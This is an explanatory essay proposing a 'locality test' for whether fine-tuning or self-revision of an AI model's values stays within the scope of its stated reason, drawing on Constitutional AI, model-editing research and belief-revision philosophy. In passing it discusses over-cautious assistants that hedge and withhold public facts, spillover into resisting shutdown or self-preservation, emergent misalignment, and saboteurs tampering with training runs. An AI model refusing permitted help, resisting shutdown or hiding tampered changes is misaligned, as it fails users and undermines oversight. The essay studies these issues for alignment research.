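# Should a Change in an AI's Values Stay Local? The Locality Test and the Spread of Narrow Fine-Tuning

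## What does it mean for a change in values to stay local?

The locality test is a proposed standard for judging changes to an AI model's values. Under this test, a legitimate change alters the model's behaviour in the situations that the reasons for the change apply to, and nowhere else. The test mainly concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers change them through further training, and training on one topic can shift behaviour on others. It applies most directly to self-revision, in which a change starts with the model's own criticism or choice and training then fixes it in place.

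### Training and measuring a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the network predicts well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model writes fluently but isn't much of an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model that had to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling.

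Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after that, from teaching it to follow instructions to shaping its manner and values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to this stage. Two methods matter most for questions about values. In supervised fine-tuning, developers pair prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Narrow fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples from a single task or topic.

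Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and compute, so many researchers use low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze each large weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, A and B, so that the network computes with W + BA instead of W. The adapter holds a small fraction of the numbers in W, but it normally acts on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the training examples.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed while people use the model, activations differ from prompt to prompt. Researchers examine activations for signs of what the network is representing.

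To measure behaviour at scale, researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge model, score each answer against a written description of a trait. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 traits in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, using at least 100 test questions per trait and scores from 0 to 100. Their judge first discarded any answer that gave no real evidence about the trait, which was sensible because most answers to most questions reveal nothing about a trait such as spitefulness.

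### What counts as a value

For the locality test, a value is a disposition that shows in behaviour across many prompts. This definition leaves open whether a model cares about anything. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used a similar definition in *Values in the Wild*, a study of 308,210 real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence an answer, and made no claim about the model's inner nature. They found 3,307 values. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while others were tied to particular settings, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice.

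The phrase "across many prompts" matters because single answers are unreliable. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered each question five times at a setting meant to keep randomness low. Both models were consistent on a mathematical task, but more than half of the questions drew inconsistent answers on a subjective one, predicting emoji for tweets. Emoji prediction is a weak proxy for values, but the result is still a reason not to infer a disposition from a single reply.

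Some of a language model's dispositions persist when its instructions change. *EigenBench* (2025) paired each of five language models with each of five instructions about character, among them "utilitarian" and "taoist", and scored the 25 combinations on how much trust each earned from the others. The instruction explained 79% of the variation in the scores, and the underlying model explained the other 21%. A short instruction can therefore outweigh a model's standing dispositions without removing them. Researchers call such a disposition a propensity once they have scored it over many prompts. Common examples are sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and power-seeking.

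### The self-revision loop

The locality question centres on a training loop with four steps. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a stated principle, and rewrites the answer to address the criticism. Training on the rewrite then makes the model more likely to answer that way on its first attempt.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the procedure as a way to make an assistant less harmful without paying people to label harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. When told to look for harm in its reply, the assistant writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the reply, it advises against the plan. The researchers ran the procedure on about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They revised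 each answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. A second stage, which became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), used a model to compare pairs of answers against a principle, and its preferences supplied the reward.

The first-stage training examples paired the original prompt with the rewritten answer and left out the criticism, which contained the reason for the change. Bai and colleagues also found many of the criticisms inaccurate or overstated, and for their larger models, asking for a rewrite without any criticism worked about as well. They kept the criticisms partly because these might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. This matters for locality because a stated reason can accompany a change without having done much to produce it. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) still uses this recipe. A critic lists the changes a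 principle requires, a reviser makes only those changes, and the model is trained by supervised fine-tuning on the prompt and the revised answer.

Training a model on its own judgements adds no new information, so it is not obvious why the model should improve. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes that pretraining already encodes human values as directions in the space of activations, but that the model makes little use of them when it answers ordinary prompts. On this account, a prompt that states a principle activates those directions, and training then leads the model to use them in its ordinary answers. The argument relies on a simplified mathematical model in which one direction governs the answers to every prompt. Under that assumption, a change learned from one set of questions also affects the answers to all others.

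Constitutional AI was not yet self-revision in the full sense, because people wrote the principles, and the rewrites were used to train a freshly pretrained model, not the assistant that had produced them. Practice has since moved closer to self-revision. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude now writes training conversations and ranks possible responses in light of the company's document on Claude's values, and this material can train later versions. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, would still object to saying that such a model modifies itself. If an outside trainer makes the change, the model has been modified, but only the larger system of model and training machinery has modified itself. This objection is fair, so self-revision is better defined by where the criticism or choice comes from, regardless of who runs the training.

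In other 2026 work, models change themselves without an outside trainer. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that diagnosed its own failures and edited the weights responsible for them, with no training run. It became 6.6 points more accurate on 490 problems it had never seen. That edit changed the model's skill, but Stroganov (2026) studied values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Both kinds of change can be undone, by deleting the revised prompt or restoring the old weights. But anyone can read a revised prompt, while nobody can tell from reading the new weights what else has changed.

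### The medicine leaflet

Suppose adults often ask a general-purpose assistant about facts printed on the leaflet in a medicine box, such as the maximum daily dose of a painkiller or how long to wait between tablets. The assistant tends to reply with warnings and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist, and it gives the figure last or not at all. When it checks its answers against a principle of respect for the people it serves, it decides that it hedges too much, because withholding a figure that anyone holding the box can read is patronising. It rewrites 500 of its answers to state the printed fact plainly, and its developer fine-tunes it on the rewritten answers.

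The complaint is realistic. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document on Claude's values that Anthropic uses in training, lists several faults of an over-cautious assistant, including needless disclaimers, condescension about people's ability to handle information, and poor answers to medical, legal or financial questions. It groups the three fields in one item because the fault is the same in each, and the model's reason for revising its leaflet answers also applies to all three. The scope of a reason is the full set of situations in which it bears on what to do, and the scope of this one extends well beyond medicine. That scope divides the model's possible behaviour into three regions.

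| Region | Examples | What a change there means |
|---|---|---|
| Training domain | An adult asks for the maximum daily dose on a leaflet | The revision has taken hold |
| Rest of the reason's scope | An adult asks what a court charges to file a claim, or what fee a bank publishes for overdrafts | The model is doing what the reason asks |
| Outside the scope | A user wants help tracking down a former partner; a user asks whether the model made a mistake; an operator tells the model to shut down | Spillover |

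A change that extends beyond the training examples is therefore not a fault in itself. If the model gives doses after the fine-tuning but still withholds a court's published fee, it has learned a habit about leaflets but not the reason for it. Developers often hope that a change will extend beyond the examples. Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advised users about their ethical dilemmas. Misconduct then fell to zero in a very different test, where the model used tools on its own and faced a dilemma itself. A concern for acting well is plausibly relevant in both settings, so the result is consistent with the locality test.

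Spillover, by contrast, is change that the reason does not support. The fact that a dose is public information has no bearing on whether to help a stalker, admit an error or accept shutdown. Hunter and colleagues use the word more broadly, for a change in any measured trait other than the one they set out to raise. If training a model towards power-seeking also increases its tendency towards self-preservation, they count that increase as spillover, even though they regard the two traits as intrinsically related. Their figures measure how far a change spreads, not whether the spread was warranted.

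Questions on the same topic can fall inside or outside the scope. If a twelve-year-old asks about the same painkiller, the prompt looks like the training examples, but the reason concerned adults, so the scope is narrower than the training domain. Askell and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which a user who claims to be a nurse asks about medications and possible overdoses. They want the model to answer if nothing makes the claim implausible, and to hold back if the business deploying it has warned that users may be emotionally vulnerable. How much of this a reason about printed leaflets covers is debatable, and any formal version of the test has to settle who sets the scope and how much change counts.

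### Why anyone would want the test

The case for locality starts from the fact that approving one change does not mean approving others. Whoever approves the leaflet revision reads the reason for it, looks through some of the 500 answers and agrees that they are better. If the same training also makes the model more willing to help a stalker, nobody has considered that change, let alone accepted it. The model hasn't approved it either, since its criticism was about public information and its endorsement covers only the argument it made.

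Local changes are also easier to review. Askell and colleagues want people to be able to find and correct mistaken values in a model, because training is imperfect and any version may have some. This is harder when a model revises its own values, because the change comes from the system being inspected. If the revision stays local, reviewers can concentrate on the behaviour that the reason for it applies to. Otherwise they have to recheck the model's behaviour everywhere after each small revision.

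Koch cites Herbert Simon's 1962 idea that many stable complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact more strongly within a group than between groups, which limits how quickly a local change spreads. Nothing in the construction of a language model guarantees that a change will stay local, since largely the same weights produce its answers about painkillers and about shutdown. Askell and colleagues report that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. They worry, for instance, that a rule of always recommending professional help could teach a model that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The most striking known case of such spread is emergent misalignment, in which broad harmful behaviour appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task.

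The leaflet revision can be misread in the same way. Each of the 500 rewritten answers fits the intended lesson, that adults may have public facts without a lecture. But each fits equally well with the lesson that caution is condescending, or that rules about disclosure are meant to be ignored.

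## How can the locality test be stated precisely?

To find out which of these lessons the model has learned, we have to compare its behaviour before and after training, on both leaflet questions and unrelated ones. The locality test states this comparison as a two-part condition, with one part for prompts inside the scope of the reason and one for all other prompts.

### The condition

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the action is a response y. The old policy π₀ gives the probability π₀(y | x) that the model answers x with y before the revision, and the new policy π₁ gives the probability π₁(y | x) that it does so afterwards.

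A reason has a scope and a direction. The scope is represented by a set S of prompts, and the direction by a score g(x, y) for how well response y to prompt x does what the reason calls for. In the leaflet case, the score could be 1 if the reply states the printed fact plainly and 0 if it doesn't.

Comparing exact wordings would be hopeless, since two replies can share no sentence and still give the same dose. The test therefore sorts responses into kinds, such as "states the fact plainly", "states it after warnings" and "withholds it", and compares how often each kind occurs. Let P₀(x) and P₁(x) be the old and new distributions over kinds of response to x. A revision is local if it meets both halves of the condition:

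- **Inside the scope:** for prompts x in S, the average score g is higher under π₁ than under π₀, except where the old answers already did what the reason calls for.
- **Outside the scope:** for prompts x not in S, the distance between P₀(x) and P₁(x) is at most a tolerance ε.

A convenient distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each kind of response. It runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). With only two kinds of response, it equals the size of the change in either one's probability. The tolerance has to be above zero because fine-tuning will move almost every probability a little. Telling a real shift from sampling noise is a separate, statistical problem.

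Whoever applies the test has to settle the scope, the prompts and the tolerance before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer can reinterpret a loosely worded reason to fit whatever happened. If the revised assistant starts giving out home addresses, for example, its developer could claim that the reason had always been about openness. A written scope with a few dozen labelled examples makes that harder. Reasonable people may disagree about some cases, such as the self-described nurse who asks about overdoses. It is better to label these undecided and leave them out of both halves of the test than to classify them after seeing the answers.

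The prompts determine which changes the test can find. A sample of ordinary traffic contains few requests from stalkers, so even a large change in how the model handles them would barely change the average. The right tolerance for each behaviour depends on the stakes. A shift of two percentage points in how often the model uses bullet points is harmless, but the same shift in how often it resists shutdown is not.

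### The leaflet revision in numbers

Suppose leaflet questions make up 30% of the assistant's requests. Before the revision, it directly answers 40% of them and 80% of all other requests, so its overall rate is 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80% = 68%. After the revision, it directly answers 90% of leaflet questions and still 80% of other requests, so its overall rate is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 80% = 83%. The rise of 15 percentage points comes entirely from leaflet questions.

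Now suppose the overall rate is 90%. Leaflet questions still contribute 27 points, so the other requests must contribute 63. The model therefore now answers 90% of those other requests directly instead of 80%. If the reason doesn't apply to them, the ten-point difference is spillover.

But the reason may apply to some of them. Suppose questions about published fees make up 10% of all requests, and the model used to answer 20% of these directly and 90% of the remaining 60% of requests, which still averages 80%. If direct answers about fees rise to 90% and nothing else changes, the overall rate is again 90%. This revision passes because published fees fall within the scope of the reason. Its totals are identical to those of the revision that failed, so we can tell the two apart only if the scope was written down beforehand.

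Averages can also hide spillover. If half of the other requests go from 80% to 90% and the other half from 80% to 70%, the overall rate stays at 83%. The overall rate can also change when the model hasn't changed any further. If users hear that the assistant gives straight answers and leaflet questions grow to half of all requests, the overall rate becomes 85%. The test therefore compares the two policies on one fixed set of prompts, either prompt by prompt or in small groups.

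### Minimal change and relevance

Logicians have studied a similar problem for beliefs since the 1980s. They ask how much else should change when new information conflicts with what someone believes. *On the logic of theory change* (1985) gave what became the dominant answer, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. In AGM, a person's beliefs form a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. To revise the set, the person removes enough sentences to make the rest consistent with the new one, then adds the new sentence and whatever then follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes the guiding idea as giving up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. On this view, an unwarranted change is the loss of a belief that the person could have kept.

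Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986) defends a similar conservatism for everyday reasoning. Harman argues that people are justified in continuing to accept what they already accept unless they have a special reason to stop. A change without such a reason is unwarranted, which is close to the second half of the locality condition.

AGM's formal rules are weaker than its guiding idea. Parikh (1999) pointed out in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* that they permit a "trivial update", in which a person who learns one thing that contradicts their beliefs discards all their other beliefs. Parikh proposed a condition of relevance to rule this out. Someone who learns they were wrong about where their children are should not change their mind about the coming election in India, because the two subjects are unrelated.

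The formal version depends on whether a set of beliefs splits. A set splits if its vocabulary divides into two separate parts, L₁ and L₂, so that a statement A in L₁ and a statement B in L₂ together generate every belief in the set. When new information C arrives in the vocabulary of L₁, the person should revise A in light of C and leave B unchanged. In Parikh's example, someone believes that Susan is beautiful and Barbara is rich. If they meet Susan and find that she is not beautiful, they should still believe that Barbara is rich. But if they had believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, the two beliefs would be connected and both might have to change.

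Parikh's condition is the closest ancestor of the locality test, with B in the role of everything outside the scope. It is harder to apply to values, because a single belief is enough to connect two subjects, and a principle such as respect for persons connects many. In *Respecting relevance in belief change* (2006), Makinson, one of AGM's originators, and Kourousias also doubt that the condition should always hold. They consider someone who believes p and q and has to give up p. AGM allows this person to keep only "p if and only if q", and so to lose q as well, although q is irrelevant to p in Parikh's sense. They think this may be acceptable if the person held the link between p and q more firmly than q itself. They also show that the loss can be prevented by rewriting the beliefs in their most finely divided form before revising them, because every irrelevant belief in that form then survives.

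How someone's beliefs are connected can affect how they should revise them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both think that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When both learn that the party won't, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to, and neither has made a mistake. Similarly, two language models could behave identically before a revision and still need to change in different ways, so the old policy alone doesn't determine the scope of a reason.

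### Rigidity and reasons for preferring

AGM treats belief as all or nothing, while Richard Jeffrey's probability kinematics deals with degrees of belief. Suppose evidence changes how likely someone finds each of several exclusive possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, without making any of them certain. If p denotes the old probabilities and q the new ones, Jeffrey's rule for any other proposition B is q(B) = Σ p(B | Aᵢ) q(Aᵢ). The rule is correct when the conditional probabilities p(B | Aᵢ) stay fixed, a condition called rigidity.

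*The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) extended rigidity to desires. Suppose a guest prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. The guest then learns by phone that they are serving fish, and so now prefers to bring white. The call should not change the preference for white given fish, which the guest already had.

Bradley notes that rigidity can fail when the manner of learning has a "non-rational effect" on someone's attitudes. A person who discovers a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it may change their beliefs and feelings in ways that don't follow from the snake's presence. Spillover is similar, since fine-tuning can also change a model in ways that the reason for it doesn't imply. However, rigidity is not a universal rule of rationality. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey himself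 denied that it always applies.

The leaflet figures fit Adams conditioning, Bradley's name for a companion to Jeffrey's rule. In Jeffrey's rule, the probabilities of the cases change and the conditional probabilities stay fixed. In the leaflet example, the cases stay at 30% and 70%, and one conditional probability rises from 40% to 90%. Adams conditioning keeps every probability given a non-leaflet question the same, which yields the total of 83%. It also requires the proportions within each kind of leaflet answer to stay fixed. If 2% of direct leaflet answers misstated the dose before the change, 2% should still do so afterwards. A strict version of the locality test could adopt this requirement, since a reason to answer plainly doesn't justify answering carelessly.

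Bradley's theory covers only preference changes caused by changes in belief, not changes of taste. A model may decide it has been patronising without learning any new fact about medicines. The theory in Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2012) suits this case better. In their account, people prefer one option to another because of the properties they are attending to, and their preferences change when different properties become salient. A fixed ranking of combinations of properties, called the weighing relation, determines what people prefer in each state of attention.

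Dietrich and List give the example of choosing between cakes. Someone who considers only sweetness is indifferent between a healthy sweet cake and an unhealthy one. Once health also becomes salient, this person prefers the healthy one, and might even choose a healthy cake that isn't sweet over an unhealthy one that is. But the person's preference between two unhealthy cakes must stay the same, and a reversal there would be the unwarranted change. In general, by one of Dietrich and List's axioms, the preference between two options does not change if neither has the newly salient property.

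In practice, the axiom suggests counting a prompt as within the scope if at least one of the likely responses has the newly salient property. In the leaflet revision, that property is "withholds a public fact from an adult". When an operator tells the model to shut down, neither complying nor resisting withholds a public fact, so the model's tendency to comply should not change.

The same theory shows how a revision could go wrong even when the AI's answers to the training prompts look right. In Dietrich and List's theory, attention changes while the weighing relation stays fixed. If the AI instead learns that caution is condescending, the weighing relation has changed, and its choices will change wherever caution matters. We can't tell from the formalism which has happened, because Dietrich and List leave what is salient to psychology.

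### Editing single facts

The closest engineering counterpart to the locality test comes from model editing, where researchers try to change one fact in a trained model without changing the others. They usually score an edit on success (the model gives the new answer), generalisation (it also gives that answer when the question is reworded) and locality (its answers about unrelated facts stay the same).

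Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, objected that this scoring leaves out the consequences of an edit. If an edit changes the footballer Lionel Messi's team to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence should change too. They call these further changes the edit's ripple effect. Its size varies widely. An edit that places Rome in France would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in the city, while one that gives the musician Prince another sibling would change little else.

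The term "ripple effects" can be confusing because Cohen and colleagues use it for changes that belong inside the scope of an edit, while *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses it for unwanted side effects, which are spillover.

To test for ripples, Cohen and colleagues had to decide in advance which facts depend on which. For each of 54 relations, such as "mother" and "sibling", they listed by hand the other relations it affects. A change of mother, for example, affects a person's siblings, aunts and uncles. They then asked about the dependent relations to check that the edit had spread far enough, and about the remaining relations to check that it had not spread too far. Listing these dependencies is the same step as fixing the scope of a reason. It was feasible for facts because family ties and geography follow rules that a researcher can write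 down, but there is no comparable list of what follows from respect for persons.

The methods that edited weights did badly on both counts, with average accuracy between 38% and 66% depending on the model and the kind of fact. On GPT-2, a method called ROME, which makes a small targeted change to the weights, got 26.5% of the logical consequences right. It got only 37.6% right on other facts about the same subject, which the model had known before the edit and which should have stayed the same. Stating the new fact in the prompt and asking the model to imagine it worked better than changing the weights, scoring 29 points higher than ROME on a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but missing the consequences of a change and disturbing unrelated facts are general ways for an edit to fail.

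Cohen and colleagues did not test whether an edit changes a model's answers about distant facts, such as the population of Poland after an edit to the capital of France. They left these out because there are too many to check and they knew of no automatic way to decide which facts an edit should affect.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that for many edits there is no settled answer about what else the model should believe. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed method for choosing among these possibilities. Other edits, such as making a model believe that the moon is made of cheese, have more consequences than anyone could list. Even modest edits are hard to score. If a model learns that a newly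 discovered species is a vertebrate, it should change its estimate of the chance that the species is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The right conclusion also depends on the model's background beliefs, which evaluations of edits had not checked.

To get around this, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world where they knew exactly what the right consequences of each edit were. They generated text about 100,000 facts with built-in dependencies, such as where a person studied affecting their likely occupation, and trained a small language model on it from scratch. A separate statistical model calculated what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each edit. The researchers then edited the language model with a very small low-rank adapter.

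Some edits should also have changed a second fact about the same person. In those cases, the model always gave the new answer to the edited question but gave the right answer about the second fact only 1% of the time. For instance, when the researchers edited where one woman had studied, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make that inference. Accuracy on facts about other people barely changed, falling from 91% to 90% on one set of questions and staying at 98% on another.

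An evaluation that measured only damage to other subjects would have given these edits excellent scores. The locality condition needs its first half because an assistant that had learned only a habit about leaflets would also show no spillover.

Undefined consequences are a bigger problem for values than for facts. In the artificial world, the dependencies determined what should follow from each edit. People have to judge where a reason about condescension applies, and the test can count only the prompts on which they agree.

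### Editing values and behaviour

*CounterMoral* (2026) extends these methods from facts to moral judgements. One edit, for example, changes a model's view that neglecting duties shows irresponsibility to the view that it shows autonomy. To check locality, the paper pairs each edit with ten neighbouring prompts that describe similar scenarios where the old judgement should still apply. The standard score is the share of these prompts on which the edited model gives the same output as before. *CounterMoral* also measures shifts in probability, which are more sensitive. If the probability of the old judgement falls from 95% to 55%, it is still the model's most likely answer, so comparing top answers would show no change. The locality condition compares whole distributions for the same reason.

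Neighbouring prompts are also limited, because they lie close to the edit, where a good reason for it might well apply, and far from matters such as shutdown, where spillover would be most worrying. A test of a value revision needs both nearby and distant prompts, each labelled by whether the reason for the revision applies, not by how closely the prompt resembles the training examples.

The word "local" can also refer to a place in the network, but the locality test concerns only behaviour. A revision can pass it however widely the changes to the weights are spread, and a small change to a few weights need not have a small effect on behaviour. A well-targeted effect also does not establish that researchers have found where a value is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the best possible edit at a randomly chosen location can change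 behaviour as effectively as aligning the full model.

Values may not be compact enough to edit in this way. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) reports attempts to edit a model so that it makes subjective evaluations as a particular expert would. The edits produced small, useful shifts, but often worked poorly when the expert's judgements were far from the model's own. The paper concludes that such behaviour is often only partly localised or stable enough to edit, if at all.

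*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) comes closest to the locality condition. It defines the aim of behaviour editing as producing a target behaviour on a chosen set of inputs while preserving the model's behaviour on all others. The chosen set serves as the scope, but the definition doesn't require a reason for including an input in it. The researchers use the same definition for edits that make an agent kinder and edits that make it harmful. An edit that made an assistant cruel to one group of users but didn't change how it treated everyone else would satisfy the definition.

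## Is locality a sound test of a legitimate revision?

The locality test requires a reason, which rules out arbitrary cruelty of that kind. But a change that has a reason and stays within its scope can still be wrong, and one that spreads further may be sound. No published author appears to defend the locality test in exactly this form. Parikh's relevance condition and Harman's conservatism come close, but both mainly concern beliefs. In ethics, Catherine Elgin holds that commitments with some initial plausibility "are not to be given up without reason", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. None of the three was writing about trained models, so a defender of the test has to argue from more general considerations.

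### The case for the test

Approving one change does not mean approving others, but people can agree to side effects in advance. Patients do so when they take a drug with known risks, and a developer could knowingly accept some spillover to get a useful revision. Consent is therefore a more direct reason to measure and disclose spillover than to forbid it.

Locality could also save reviewers a lot of work. Suppose they have 1,000 test prompts. If a change could appear anywhere, they might have to spread the prompts over 50 topics, with 20 for each. If the rate of harmful answers on one topic had risen from 1% to 5%, 20 prompts would produce at most one harmful answer about three times in four, and the reviewers would probably miss the rise. If they could count on the change staying local, they could use most of the prompts in and around its scope. But they can't know a change is local without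 testing elsewhere, so locality would save them work only once a training method has a record of keeping changes local.

Finally, a change that no reason explains must have some other explanation. If the leaflet training makes the assistant less willing to accept shutdown, the cause may be an accident of training, a flaw in the examples or tampering. Suppose that half of all faulty or tampered training runs cause spillover, and one in twenty sound runs does. Finding spillover then multiplies the odds that the run was faulty or tampered with by ten, while finding none only about halves them. Finding no spillover is much weaker evidence because a careful saboteur would keep the change local.

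### Legitimacy as a matter of process

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly influence how those values change. Legitimacy here depends on how a change comes about. Whether the new value is good is a separate question, which is confusing because a change of values also changes the standard for answering it.

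Two people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. One suspects the music has something valuable in it, listens attentively for weeks and gradually learns to appreciate it. The other joins a cult that venerates jazz and instils the taste with drugs and coercive persuasion. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A third person, who becomes obsessed after a recommendation algorithm keeps serving jazz videos, falls in between, because nobody coerced this person but commercial incentives largely steered the process.

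*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, similarly distinguishes distorted values from genuine moral learning. Users who change their position still count as having learned if they reflect on the AI's perspective, integrate it thoughtfully and feel that the new view represents their own values. This criterion depends on how they reached the view, regardless of how far the change spreads.

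How a change came about therefore doesn't determine how far it spreads. The cult member's new taste might affect nothing else, while careful reflection might change a great deal. But a locality check is still useful when the learner is a language model, because it tests the effects of training, which is separate from the model's deliberation and not controlled by its reasoning. The jazz listener notices changes along the way and can stop. A model can reason well about leaflets and then undergo fine-tuning that alters it in ways it never considered. It normally can't stop the training partway through, although its developer can halt the run or restore the old weights.

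Ammann also warns that AI systems could block legitimate changes in people's values. A locality test that treated every broad change as suspect would likewise block legitimate changes in models' values.

### When one case changes many judgements

Moral philosophers' dominant method, reflective equilibrium, allows very broad changes. John Rawls proposed that people start from their considered judgements, look for principles that explain them, and adjust both until they agree. In the narrow version, the starting judgements change only slightly. Rawls and Norman Daniels favoured the wide version, in which people also weigh rival principles, arguments and background theories, and may revise any judgement. Rawls accepted that someone's sense of justice might undergo a "radical shift". If good moral reasoning can overturn so much, a change is not illegitimate merely because it spreads.

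A single comparison can be enough to start such a change. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call this moral consistency reasoning, and give an example from occupied Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother concluded that they had to give him up, because they would all be killed if he were found there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She could find no morally relevant difference between the two cases, and changed her mind. Kumar and May argue in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* that this kind of reasoning can also improve attitudes to charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat. Other philosophers doubt that the evidence shows such reasoning caused much historical progress.

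These cases are compatible with the locality test because the reasons extend as far as the changes do. The mother's reason for wanting a family to shelter Marius applies equally to Baalsrud, so the test permits her new judgement about Baalsrud. An assistant that moves from leaflets to court fees also passes, because its reason applies to both.

But consistency alone can't settle the scope of a revision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that someone whose principle is "don't lie to your friends" can consistently lie to strangers. An assistant could just as consistently state public facts about medicines and withhold those about courts. Anyone who calls that a failure has to judge that the difference between a medicine leaflet and a court's list of fees doesn't matter morally.

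The locality test also needs a scope before training starts, but people using reflective equilibrium discover how far their reasons extend as they go. The two are compatible if the model works through a range of cases beforehand and the developer records where the reasoning leads. A case that turns up later is treated as a separate revision, which is slower but keeps each change open to inspection.

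The outcome of deliberation may still depend on how the cases are presented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 experiment by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and expertise did not reduce the effect. Developers can at least rerun a model's deliberation from the same starting point with the cases in a different order. If the verdict on a case changes between runs, that case belongs among the undecided ones.

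### Reasons that change with context

If Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons is right, a reason may have no stable scope. According to holism, something that counts in favour of an action or belief in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In Dancy's example, the fact that an object looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But for someone who believes that a drug has swapped red and blue in their vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that the object is blue, and no reason at all to believe that it is red.

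The leaflet reason also depends on context. The fact that a dose is public normally favours stating it, but it may no longer count in favour at all if the user has just mentioned planning an overdose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls a feature like the user's plan a defeater, meaning a feature of the context that stops something from being a reason. Since a defeater can appear in any conversation, no list of topics can define the scope.

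Some defenders of moral principles accept holism but think that the effects of context follow rules. Kant, on one reading, held that a person's happiness counts in favour of an action only when it is consistent with the moral law, so a principle determines how its force varies. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, goes further and argues that some reasons seem never to vary. An animal's suffering, for instance, always counts against an action that causes it. Crisp also objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. That could be true of the leaflet reason. Public availability matters because withholding a public fact treats an adult as incapable of handling it, and this deeper reason may apply more consistently across cases than public availability does.

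The locality test can work without settling this dispute, because it needs labelled prompts but no general principle behind them. A particularist, who thinks moral judgement doesn't depend on principles, could label each prompt by looking closely at the case. But reviewers can infer a lot about the unlabelled prompts from 300 well-chosen labelled ones if a rule connects them all, and less if every case needs its own judgement.

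Dancy's idea of a default reason offers a practical compromise. On this view, pain is bad by default, so only the cases where it isn't bad need explaining. Reviewers could similarly treat the leaflet reason as applying whenever an adult asks for a public fact, unless they can name a consideration that defeats it.

### Reasons too vague to fail

Suppose that before training, the developer records "respect users as capable adults" as the reason for the revision and "all conversations" as its scope. The developer then can't widen the scope later, but it is already so wide that the developer could use it to excuse almost any change in the model's behavior.

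The first half of the locality condition is part of the remedy. A developer who claims all conversations as the scope has to show that answers improved in all of them, wherever there was room for improvement. This is a demanding requirement if improvement is scored precisely. But if "respect" can mean whatever the new answers do, the revision will always pass. One safeguard is to show people the written reason for the revision alongside pairs of old and new answers, without revealing which is which. If they can't agree on which answer fits the reason better, the reason is too vague to test.

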